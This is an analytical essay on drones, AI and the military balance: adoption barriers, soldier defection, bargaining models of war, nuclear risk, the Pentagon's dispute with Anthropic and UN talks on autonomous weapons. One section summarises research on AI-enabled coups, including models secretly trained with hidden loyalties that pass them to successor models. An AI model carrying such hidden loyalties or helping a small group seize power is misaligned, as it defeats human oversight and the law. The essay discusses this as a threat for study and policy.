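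Low wages make drone factories cheaper to run. The Kyiv Engineering Corps, a Ukrainian manufacturer, pays its average worker $500 a month, about a tenth of what a comparable American earns. Training a pilot takes longer than building a drone. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025, and soldiers there say a pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. Better autonomy would reduce the need for skilled pilots, which would help most where people are scarce.

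The cheap items on this list go into a single drone, while the expensive ones connect thousands of drones to one another and to the rest of an army's information.

### The case that AI spreads power

For decades the United States made up for its enemies' greater numbers with better technology, first with nuclear weapons early in the Cold War and later with stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons. Scharre argues that this approach will not work with drones and AI. Governments kept earlier military technologies secret, but companies develop AI for civilian customers around the world. Chinese companies also train their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation, which gives them much of the benefit at a fraction of the cost. Scharre expects China's military to have models as capable as those in Maven within a few months of the United States, and other armies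 and armed groups to get similar tools fairly soon.

Opponents in war normally have nearly equal technology. Scharre cites a study by the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who found that the average gap between opponents' technology in land wars from 1956 to 1992 was less than three years. Scharre concludes that how armies use their equipment usually matters more than how new it is.

Scharre's evidence is strongest for the United States and China, however, and parity between them may weaken American dominance without helping Iran or a rebel group. Rebels could download a model as good as the one in Maven, but they would have none of the satellite images and intercepted calls that Maven feeds it. Scharre thinks computing power is an advantage worth defending, and he wants the United States to restore its ban on selling advanced chips to China. President Trump approved sales of one such chip,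 Nvidia's H200, in January 2026, though none had reached China by April. Scharre hopes that restricting access to models will, at most, extend a three-month lead to 18 months.

### The case that AI concentrates power

Cheap drones may help weaker armies only for a while, according to a 2026 essay on the Carnegie AI Safety blog. The essay predicts that drones will go beyond guiding themselves on the final approach to a target and will carry small language models that run whole missions, with one operator directing a swarm in ordinary words. Any country could install such a model, but the drone would still need to know where enemy units were, what had moved and which building was a hospital. Only the United States and China collect that kind of information on a large scale. In 2024 the US military's Maven system drew on 179 live feeds from land, sea, air, space and computer networks.

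The essay uses the opening of the war on Iran to show what might change. After American sensors detected a target, the data had to leave the country, pass through Maven and return as an order to a weapon, which could take hours. If drones already circling overhead had received the data directly, they could have struck within minutes, leaving Iranian crews far less time to launch their own missiles and drones.

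The argument is plausible, but such drones do not exist yet. Steckler reports that models able to reason about visual input still run too slowly on the computers that small drones can carry. AI is improving quickly, so this may soon change.

The essay also underestimates how much weaker states can see for themselves. Ukraine buys commercial satellite images and receives intelligence from its allies, though the providers can withdraw both. A state defending one front or one strait can watch most of it with its own drones, while a power attacking a whole country from a distance needs satellites. Weaker states can also deceive enemy sensors. Russia and Ukraine both use inflatable decoys and fake bunkers, and US Marines once fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes. If thousands of drones shared one picture of the battlefield, an error in it would mislead all of them.

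### Why access is not enough

Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, developed a theory that helps explain why armies with access to the same technology benefit from it so differently. His 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, traces the differences to adoption capacity, an organisation's ability both to pay for a new technology and to reorganise itself to use it well.

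| | Little reorganisation needed | Much reorganisation needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap** | Almost everyone adopts it, and nobody stays ahead for long | New and flexible organisations gain, and older ones fall behind |
| **Expensive** | Rich powers adopt it and keep their lead | Few adopt it, and those that succeed gain a great deal |

Aircraft carriers were expensive and required a lot of reorganisation. Britain built the first ones but fell behind Japan and the United States, partly because it put the air force in charge of naval aviation. Suicide bombing was cheap but hard for established groups to adopt. Newer movements such as Hamas took it up, while the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which had fought in other ways for decades, did not.

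In Horowitz's theory, cheap drones resemble suicide bombing if an army gives them a central role, because they require little money but major organizational change. Giving each platoon a quadcopter changes little, but fighting mainly with drones requires new units, new training and commanders willing to set aside the weapons on which they built their careers. The theory therefore implies that young armies and rebel groups will quickly adopt drones as a main weapon and that the United States will struggle to do so, however much it spends.

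### Why the United States is short of cheap drones

The Replicator programme aimed for thousands of drones but delivered hundreds, and money was only one of its problems. The Pentagon gave it no budget of its own, so it had to use the armed services' existing funds and contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft. Most of those delivered were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had struggled against Russian jamming in Ukraine. The units that received them got no new doctrine for using them.

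The Pentagon has since committed more than $1 billion to produce 340,000 drones by 2027. That is about $3,000 each. The same money would buy only 10,000 Switchblades. The Army wants at least a million drones by 2028, about as many as Ukraine makes in three months.

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, published his study of the obstacles with the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, in August 2026. He sorts them into eight groups.

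| Barrier | American example |
|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones cannot carry computers powerful enough for the best models |
| Culture | The Army paired Apache helicopters with ageing Shadow drones until 2025, though some units left the drones at home |
| Bureaucracy | Separate offices managed the Switchblade's airframe and its munition |
| Politics | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone |
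| Industry | A builder of unmanned boats competes with AI data centres for engines |
| Testing | The Pentagon cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74 percent in 2025, which could undermine trust in new weapons |
| Integration | During the 2024 fighting with the Houthis, a warship's captain postponed an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat |
| Oversight | Pilots waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s |

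Steckler wants to keep some of these. Testing and human control over the use of force protect soldiers and civilians, and soldiers may refuse to use systems they do not trust.

A threat to a country's survival lowers most of the barriers to adopting new weapons. Ukraine used to take one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system, and can now do it in as little as two weeks. Mack's imbalance of interests therefore has another effect, since the side fighting for survival will probably also adopt new weapons faster. But Ukraine's leaders at first resisted FPV drones and later fibre-optic ones because they looked crude, and Russia, whose survival was not at stake, copied Ukraine's FPV drones within a year. A war with China might also push the United States to adapt, but Steckler warns that it could be too late by then, since the United States has no substitute for many Chinese components.

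The American record includes some successes. In the summer of 2025, SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract to build LUCAS, the American copy of the Shahed. LUCAS was flying in combat less than a year later. A Ukrainian company working with a British partner came first in the opening round of a Pentagon drone competition, so the United States can also buy from abroad what it is slow to develop.

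AI software has spread more easily than drones. The Pentagon reports that three million of its staff have access to language models and more than a million have used them. This contrast fits Horowitz's theory, since Maven speeds up the kind of air campaign American forces already knew how to run.

### When soldiers refuse orders

AI may also affect how much power a government has over its own people. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police who will obey them. In February 1917 the Petrograd garrison joined the crowds its officers had ordered it to shoot, and the Russian tsar fell within days. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law, but the troops he sent to parliament did not stop its members from voting against it, and he lifted it within hours. Refusal doesn't always work. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, would not lead his army into Beijing,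 so the government found other commanders, whose troops killed hundreds of people or more.

The best-known data on security forces refusing orders come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008). It compares 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to bring down a government, end an occupation or win independence. It counts a defection only when security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale, so ordinary desertion does not qualify.

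| | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Share that succeeded | 53% | 26% |
| Share of the successes in which security forces defected | about 52% | about 32% |
| Effect of defections on the odds of success | about 46 times higher | No clear effect |

The figure of 46 applies to the ratio of successes to failures, not to the probability of success. Suppose that without defections there were one success for every two failures, a 33 percent chance of success if we leave out partial successes. Multiplying that ratio by 46 gives 23 successes for every failure, or a 96 percent chance, so defections would make success about three times as likely.

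Stephan and Chenoweth warn that their data cannot show whether defections cause campaigns to succeed. They did not record the order of events, and soldiers may abandon a government because it is already losing. Nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns also had no large defections from the security forces. They suggest that in many of the revolutions of 1989, civil servants and other civilians withdrew their support instead. Rulers would still have needed those civilians even if machines had replaced every soldier.

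### Could a ruler do without soldiers?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) that advanced AI could let a small group seize power with very little help from others. A head of state might insist that military machines obey him personally, regardless of the law. A few people at an AI company might secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and that model might pass the loyalty on to successors it helps build. A small group might also keep a far more capable AI to itself and use it to plan a coup, hack its opponents and design weapons.

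They do not think a ruler would have to automate the whole army. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the armed forces did not intervene. Automating a small part of an army could therefore matter a great deal if that part were stationed in the capital.

No government today has machines that could hold a capital city. Surveillance is further along, as the checkpoints in Hebron show, and it reduces the number of police a government needs. Remote control might also weaken soldiers' check on the government before full autonomy does. Soldiers facing an unarmed crowd can see whom they are about to kill, and some of the soldiers may live in the same city. A drone pilot can work from another province, which gives a government the same advantage China's leaders gained in 1989 by bringing in troops from elsewhere.

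One objection is that machines still need engineers, who can refuse too. Suppose each engineer has a 5 percent chance of refusing and decides independently. The chance that everyone obeys is then 36 percent for a technical team of 20 and less than 1 percent for a team of 100. But a ruler can choose 20 people for their loyalty much more carefully than 20,000, and one refusal may not stop the machines.

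Hacking is a more serious problem for a would-be dictator. Machines that run the same software have the same flaws, so an intruder could disable thousands of them at once or turn them against their owner. Protesters are unlikely to have the skill to do this, but foreign governments or insiders planning their own coup might. A cautious ruler may therefore keep some soldiers in case his machines are hacked.

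Military AI could also be built to refuse unlawful orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want governments to require that it obey the law and decline to help with coups, and want outside experts to test models for hidden loyalties. This would preserve the check that soldiers provide when they can refuse orders, but only if the ruler could not order engineers to remove it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends a different safeguard, spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties.

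### Can the makers refuse?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has tested whether an AI company can limit what a government does with its models. Anthropic has supplied AI to the US military since June 2024 and was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. Its contracts did not allow the military to use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed that the Pentagon's AI contracts should permit "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept.

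Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to serve national defence, according to TechRadar. Anthropic refused on 26 February. It said it did not want to take part in operational decisions, which belong to the military, and that its two exceptions concerned broad kinds of use. The war on Iran began on 28 February, with Claude reportedly running inside Maven. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

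A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one on 25 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The government's concern is reasonable, because an army cannot easily rely on a supplier that might change or withdraw its software during a war, and many people would rather have an elected government than a company decide how the country fights.

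Critics are concerned that the government was punishing Anthropic. It could have bought from someone else, but it used a power that Congress had designed to keep out hostile foreign suppliers. Leaders in national security, business and technology called this a "category error" in a letter that the Foundation for American Innovation published before the designation took effect. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

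On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It claims that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

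Whatever the court decides, Anthropic's refusal did not deprive the Pentagon of AI. OpenAI and Google signed contracts without the limits Anthropic had demanded, although more than 1,000 of their employees had signed a letter urging them to refuse. Similarly, when Google left Project Maven in 2018 after its employees protested, the Pentagon continued the project with other companies. One company's refusal can embarrass and delay a government, but it cannot stop the government unless the other companies refuse too.

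Open-weight models weaken this check further, because a company cannot withdraw a model that a government has already downloaded. Models that help a weaker state catch up with a superpower would also help its ruler avoid relying on a reluctant supplier.

### Rivals, rebels and citizens

Orwell thought modern weapons were strengthening both governments against their citizens and industrial countries against poorer ones. AI may have one of these effects without the other.

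Among states, AI has so far spread the power to inflict losses more than the power to conquer. Iran and Ukraine can damage forces they could not have reached twenty years ago. The United States and China still have by far the most computing power and the most satellites, so a lasting lead could reverse this spread, and their rivals would have reason to sabotage it.

Drones have let insurgents in Myanmar and the Sahel attack from the air, while governments have gained surveillance that makes it dangerous for rebels to gather in large numbers. The condition of the government's army has mattered more than either of these gains.

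AI seems more likely to concentrate power in the hands of rulers than to spread it to citizens, and cheap drones may not help citizens much. Stephan and Chenoweth found that violent campaigns succeeded half as often as nonviolent ones. They argue that soldiers are less likely to change sides when the opposition is trying to kill them. Protesters who took up drones might therefore lose their best chance of winning over the army.

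Iran is an example of a government that is weak abroad but strong at home. It killed thousands of protesters over the winter of 2025–26, and enough of its security forces obeyed orders to keep it in power. Weeks later it went to war with the United States, and cheap drones helped it survive the war.

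## What would each outcome do to global stability?

If AI concentrates military power, weaker states will probably get worse terms in disputes. Some will try to build nuclear weapons or to stop a rival before it gets too far ahead. If AI spreads military power, more governments and armed groups will be able to hurt one another, which may deter some attacks but means more disputes could turn violent. Either change is more dangerous if it happens quickly.

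### The bargaining model of war

Gartzke's theory of automated war builds on an older argument that both sides would do better to settle than to fight. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that such a settlement exists under very broad conditions and asked what stops leaders from reaching it.

Suppose two sides dispute something worth 1 that they could divide, such as territory or the revenue from a strait. The stronger side would win all of it with probability p. A war would cost the stronger side c_S and the weaker side c_W, measured as shares of the same prize. The stronger side expects to gain p − c_S from fighting, so it will reject any smaller share. The weaker side expects (1 − p) − c_W, so it will give up at most p + c_W. Both prefer a deal to war when:

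p − c_S < stronger side's share < p + c_W

The numbers below are invented, and no share can go below 0 or above 1.

| Situation | p | c_S | c_W | Stronger side's share in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger side fights with soldiers | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.70 to 0.95 |
| Stronger side replaces soldiers with machines | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.78 to 0.95 |
| The machines also improve its chance of winning | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.93 to 1.00 |
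| Weaker side gets long-range drones | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.50 to 0.95 |
| Weaker side gets a nuclear weapon | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0 to 0.95 |

When machines cut the stronger side's cost of fighting from 0.10 to 0.02, only the bottom of the range moves. The most the weaker side can keep falls from 30 to 22 percent of the prize, because the stronger side would now rather fight than accept less than 78 percent. If the two sides always settled halfway along the range, the weaker side's share would fall from 17.5 to 13.5 percent without any fighting.

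A narrower range of acceptable deals does not cause war by itself, since there is still a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon thinks rational leaders may miss it because they have private information and bluff, which is also Gartzke's explanation, or because they cannot trust each other to keep an agreement.

Private information becomes more dangerous as the bargaining range narrows. Suppose the stronger side thinks it has a 90 percent chance of winning, while the weaker side puts that chance at 70 percent. With soldiers, the stronger side demands at least 0.80 and the weaker side will concede up to 0.85, so they can still settle. With machines, the stronger side demands at least 0.88, and no deal satisfies both. The two sides can settle only if their estimates differ by less than their combined costs of fighting, which fall here from 0.25 to 0.17. If Gartzke is right that battles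 between machines reveal little about resolve, such disagreements could also last longer.

The model treats each side as a single decision-maker, but Fearon recognised that leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Such leaders already lose little by going to war, and machines reduce their losses further.

### Why a fast shift in power can cause war

Leaders may also fight because they expect to be weaker soon. For example, two countries might dispute territory worth one unit a year for ten years. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of winning all of it, and each would lose 1 unit to the fighting. Sharing the territory equally would give each country 5 units, while war would give each only 4 on average (half of 10, minus 1).

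Now suppose one country's chance of winning will drop to 10 percent next year. A war over the remaining 9 units would then be worth nothing to it (0.9 minus a cost of 0.9), so its rival would have no reason to leave it anything. Even if the rival gave it the whole territory this year, it would get only 1 unit by waiting but 4 by attacking now. The rival would promise to keep sharing, since it wants to avoid a war too, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it was stronger.

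After a smaller shift, the rival could compensate the declining country. If the declining country's chance of winning fell only to 45 percent, a war next year would still be worth 3.15 units to it. The rival could then prevent an attack by conceding the territory this year, which would bring the declining country's total to 4.15 units.

Japan's leaders faced a choice like this in 1941. The United States was building a navy that would soon be much larger than theirs, so they attacked while they still had some chance. The American and Israeli attack on Iran in 2026 also fits the pattern. An Iranian nuclear weapon would have been a large and sudden shift in power, and neither side trusted the other to keep an agreement. The United States had left the previous nuclear deal in 2018.

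### Concentration, coercion and nuclear weapons

Concentrated power might produce fewer wars if, as Gartzke suggests, some weaker states give in without fighting. In March 1939 Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague, and the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, signed his country over to Germany. Such events do not appear in lists of wars, so the world can look more peaceful while small states lose their independence.

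A nuclear weapon is the most obvious protection. In the table, it makes war so damaging that the stronger side would rather get nothing than fight. Governments could draw the same lesson from recent history. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and its ruler fell in 2011 to rebels with NATO air support. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, although it never had full control of them. Nobody has invaded North Korea since it tested a bomb in 2006. But trying to get a weapon is dangerous, because the prospect of a sudden shift in power gives rivals a reason to attack early. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Iran has now suffered a much larger attack.

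Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that a nuclear-armed state may feel compelled to rely more on its nuclear weapons if its opponent has a large advantage in automated conventional forces. A perceived advantage would be enough. Relying more on nuclear weapons would offset the opponent's advantage, but it would also bring every serious crisis closer to nuclear war.

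AI could also threaten nuclear weapons themselves by helping an enemy find missile launchers and submarines. A successful first strike would have to find nearly all of them. If a country has 50 mobile launchers and its enemy has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest, the chance of destroying all 50 is only 8 percent. Even at 99 percent per launcher, it is about 61 percent. The war on Iran suggests that such success rates are still far from achievable, since many of Iran's mobile launchers reportedly survived weeks of bombing. Nuclear deterrence probably survives the surveillance of 2026, though a nervous government may not want to rely on that.

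Automation gives a weaker nuclear power a way to make sure it can retaliate. Such a state could automate part of its launch procedure, as the Soviet Union did in the 1980s with its Perimeter system, or put warheads on unmanned vehicles, such as the Poseidon torpedo that Russia is developing. Horowitz and colleagues expect the states that most fear losing their ability to retaliate to accept the most dangerous kinds of automation. A regime that fears a coup might also prefer a system that a few trusted people can control.

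The risks include accidental escalation, in which a malfunction or error causes an act that nobody intended, and inadvertent escalation, in which a state acts deliberately without realising that it has crossed its enemy's red line. Operators may also trust a faulty warning because it came from a computer. But good automation could improve reliability and give leaders more time to decide. The three researchers expect cautious bureaucracies to be slow to use machine learning in nuclear operations. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, though neither country has offered a way to verify compliance.

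### Sabotaging a rival's AI

The fastest shift in power would come from one country building AI far ahead of everyone else's. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would not wait for this to happen. It defines superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of advantage a country might gain from AI. It might gain the power to subdue others without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys a rival's infrastructure. Or it might gain a "strategic monopoly" by finding every nuclear submarine or building a missile shield that works. Rivals would also have reason to fear a country that lost control of its AI. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect threatened states to sabotage the leader's project, first with covert cyberattacks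 that spoil the training of a model and then, if necessary, with strikes on data centres.

They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction", and think it already describes relations between the AI superpowers. The threat is supposed to deter a dash for dominance, so that nobody has to carry it out. To keep this deterrence stable, they recommend that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, allow outsiders some view of their data centres and build them far from cities. They also want to keep advanced chips away from "rogue actors", which they define to include small pariah states as well as terrorists. A balance between superpowers might protect small states from domination by any one of them, but the chip restrictions would leave some of those states permanently behind.

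Sabotage delayed Iran's nuclear programme but did not settle the dispute over it, and the attacks grew. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand of Iran's centrifuges. Iran replaced them and later installed many more. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran eight months later. Between nuclear powers, fear of retaliation might stop such escalation, but it might also make a threat to bomb the other side's data centres hard to believe.

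Deciding when to act would also be difficult. AI improves step by step, often in ways that outsiders cannot see, whereas a nuclear test is unmistakable. A government might wait for proof and act too late, or act on suspicion and start a war over a model that posed no threat.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that AI would give any country such a lasting advantage. To exploit it, a country would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could bear, which would require several difficult technical breakthroughs at once. But they accept that fear of an American breakthrough could provoke an attack even if the breakthrough was impossible. They note that experts disagree sharply about how likely such a preventive war is, with Hendrycks and colleagues among those who think it most likely.

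One proposed alternative is for the United States to convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival. It could make public promises that would hurt its own interests if broken, or instruct its AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty. It could also take steps that would make it difficult or impossible for it to dominate other countries, though many of these depend on technology that does not exist yet.

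Patell and Guest acknowledge the problems, which also cause the wars in the ten-year example. A promise that binds a country today may mean little to it once it is far more powerful, and a later government may have different intentions. Restraint is hardest to prove if everyone is certain that America will gain overwhelming power. If rivals doubt that, or expect to catch up, a small increase in their confidence in American restraint may be enough to stop them from attacking. Building that confidence is a more modest aim than perfect trust, and it seems worth trying alongside any plan for deterrence.

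### If more actors can strike

When power spreads, the weaker side gets better terms. In the table, long-range drones raise the stronger side's cost to 0.30, and the weaker side can hold out for half the prize. Something like this seems to have happened in Yemen. In March 2022 the Houthis hit an oil depot in Jeddah, and a week later Saudi Arabia accepted a truce that largely ended its bombing. The Saudis were under other pressures too, and their peace with the Houthis lasted only until 2026.

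As more actors can strike at long range, the number of pairs that can fight each other also grows. Ten states make 45 possible pairs, and 30 states make 435. If every pair had a one-in-a-thousand chance of war each year, the chance of at least one war would be 4 percent with ten states and 35 percent with 30. Better deterrence would then have to make each pair about ten times safer to keep the total risk constant. The real increase in risk would be smaller because most pairs have no quarrel.

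Deterrence also requires the victim to know whom to punish. In September 2019 drones and missiles hit Saudi Arabia's Abqaiq oil plant and briefly cut the country's output by about half. The Houthis claimed the attack, but the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran. Neither government launched a military strike in return. In September 2025 unidentified drones closed Copenhagen's airport for several hours. Denmark's prime minister suspected Russia but had no proof.

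Identifying the attacker will become harder as drone designs spread. Several forces now use Shahed-type drones, so wreckage may show who designed a drone but not who launched it. A state with good radar can trace the flight path, unless the drones took off close to the target.

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near air bases deep inside Russia, including one in Siberia. They hit bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about 20. Russia's published nuclear doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons in response to attacks that would disrupt its nuclear forces, but Russia responded with conventional missiles and drones. Its land-based missiles and submarines were untouched, and it was clear that Ukraine was responsible. An anonymous attack on a nuclear power's forces during a crisis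 could have much worse consequences.

### Do lost drones cause less escalation than lost pilots?

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia denied having lost one. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet and a pilot died. Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, struck a Turkish supply convoy and announced sanctions. In the doctoral thesis *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) uses this contrast to introduce a theory that leaders will send drones where they would not risk a crew, but will react less strongly when they lose one. Drones can also collect intelligence that helps each side avoid misreading the other.

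Lin-Greenberg tested the theory with survey experiments, wargames and historical case studies. In the surveys, members of the public and of the military read about crises involving either crewed or uncrewed aircraft, then decided whether to send forces, how to respond to a shootdown, or how to treat an aircraft intruding into their airspace. In the wargames, teams of military participants worked through similar crises that differed in the type of aircraft involved. The case studies covered American reconnaissance flights during the Cold War and Israeli drone operations from the 1960s onwards.

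One study found strong evidence that drones made people more willing to start military operations, and that losing a drone produced less demand for retaliation than losing a crewed aircraft. These findings suggest that military confrontations will become more frequent but seldom grow into wider wars.

Real incidents are mostly consistent with the laboratory findings. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment, saying that killing perhaps 150 people would be disproportionate. The United States has since lost dozens of Reaper drones without widening a war in response.

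But Lin-Greenberg's conclusions concern drones that replace crewed aircraft, in crises where the drone is the main thing at risk, so they are much less informative about drones that kill people. In January 2024 an Iraqi militia's one-way attack drone killed three American soldiers in Jordan, and the United States hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Three months later Iran launched about 300 drones and missiles at Israel, which stopped nearly all of them with its allies' help and responded with one small strike. The number of deaths seems to matter more than whether the weapon had a crew. If so, good air defence also helps to prevent escalation, because leaders face less pressure to retaliate when fewer people die.

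Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, are more pessimistic. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons will obey the laws of war and kill no more civilians than human soldiers do, but like Gartzke, they still expect wars to become more frequent. Even if automation cut the deaths in each war by 40 percent, total deaths would rise if the number of wars grew by more than two-thirds.

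Unlike Lin-Greenberg, they fear that minor clashes between equals will grow into major wars. They agree with Gartzke that much weaker opponents will turn to attacks such as terrorism and assassination. They also warn that with few people on the battlefield, journalists and even a country's own leaders will find it harder to discover what its machines have done.

These claims rest on argument rather than testing, and the survey experiments on drones and public support found small effects at most. Lin-Greenberg has the better evidence on escalation for now, but it comes from crises in which one or two aircraft were lost. Nobody has run a comparable test with thousands of drones acting faster than officers can follow.

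Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend that governments keep a significant number of people on the battlefield. In the bargaining model, the stronger side would be deliberately keeping its own cost of war high. The proposal is coherent, but it asks a government to endanger its soldiers for other countries' security, and few voters would accept that.

### United Nations talks in autumn 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Since 2024, a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems has worked on a draft set of rules.

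As of December 2025, the draft *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening. It would prohibit any whose effects their users cannot anticipate and limit, and it calls for human judgement and control suited to the context. It also says that states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and should be able to switch the weapons off in time.

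The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, after the United States and Russia had weakened it. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports that a *Washington Post* investigation found the two countries had forced the removal of a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. Tan's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), an account of the same investigation for China's state news agency, adds that they removed language requiring the weapons to be predictable and reliable. They made these changes on the last day, in a closed meeting. Each country brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

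Diplomats gave very different accounts of the result when they met later that month. The group's chairman, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called it "a monumental result", according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia said it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions. Turkey stated for the record that the wording on control and human judgement created no new legal standards, according to another United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, according to its *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

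Those negotiations did not begin. At the convention's review conference in Geneva in November, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed a mandate to negotiate. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority supported a binding protocol by 2028 but repeatedly made concessions. On 21 November, after Russia objected, "negotiate" was changed to "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the same outcome. Governments will spend two more years on a possible accord, with no commitment that it will be binding.

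Voluntary agreements are doing no better. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student project at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that only 35 of the 85 countries at a February summit on military AI signed its declaration. The United States and China did not sign. The Pentagon is also rewriting its directive on autonomous weapons, as President Trump ordered, and had not published the new version by late September.

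### Would the proposed rules help the weaker side?

Most of the proposed rules would hardly change the balance between strong and weak, because they leave out the weapons that most affect it. The draft's definition probably excludes drones with terminal guidance, Shaheds flying to fixed coordinates, and decision-support systems such as Maven and Lavender, because people still choose or approve the targets. The rules that would change the balance would not affect every kind of weaker side in the same way.

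| Proposed rule | Status | Whom it would restrict most |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on area, duration and number of attacks | In the December 2025 draft | Occupiers who want to patrol with machines |
| Human review of targets selected by AI | Deleted in September | Armies that process many targets quickly |
| No autonomous weapons that target people | Proposed by the Red Cross | Armies hunting insurgents, and defenders short of infantry |
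| Only targets that are military by nature | Proposed by the Red Cross | Anyone attacking refineries, ports or buildings |

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants any future treaty to ban autonomous weapons from targeting people and to limit them to objects that are military by nature. A tank or a warship meets that test, while a house or a bridge becomes a lawful target only because of how someone uses it. Insurgents would gain from both rules, since they have few tanks and their enemies could not use autonomous weapons against fighters on foot. Ukraine might lose, because autonomous drones could be most useful against the small groups of infantry that attack it.

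Compliance would be hard to check because the difference between a drone that follows a chosen target and one that chooses its own may be a software update, which inspectors cannot see from outside. Armed groups would not be parties to the treaty, although its rules could apply to governments fighting them.

Supporters of a ban could negotiate a treaty outside the convention and without the great powers, as campaigners did with anti-personnel landmines in 1997. More than 160 countries joined that treaty, though the United States, Russia and China never did. Landmines are cheap and help a defender hold ground with few soldiers. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the treaty because they feared Russia, and Ukraine also moved to abandon its obligations. Weaker states beside a much stronger one may likewise abandon a ban on autonomous weapons.
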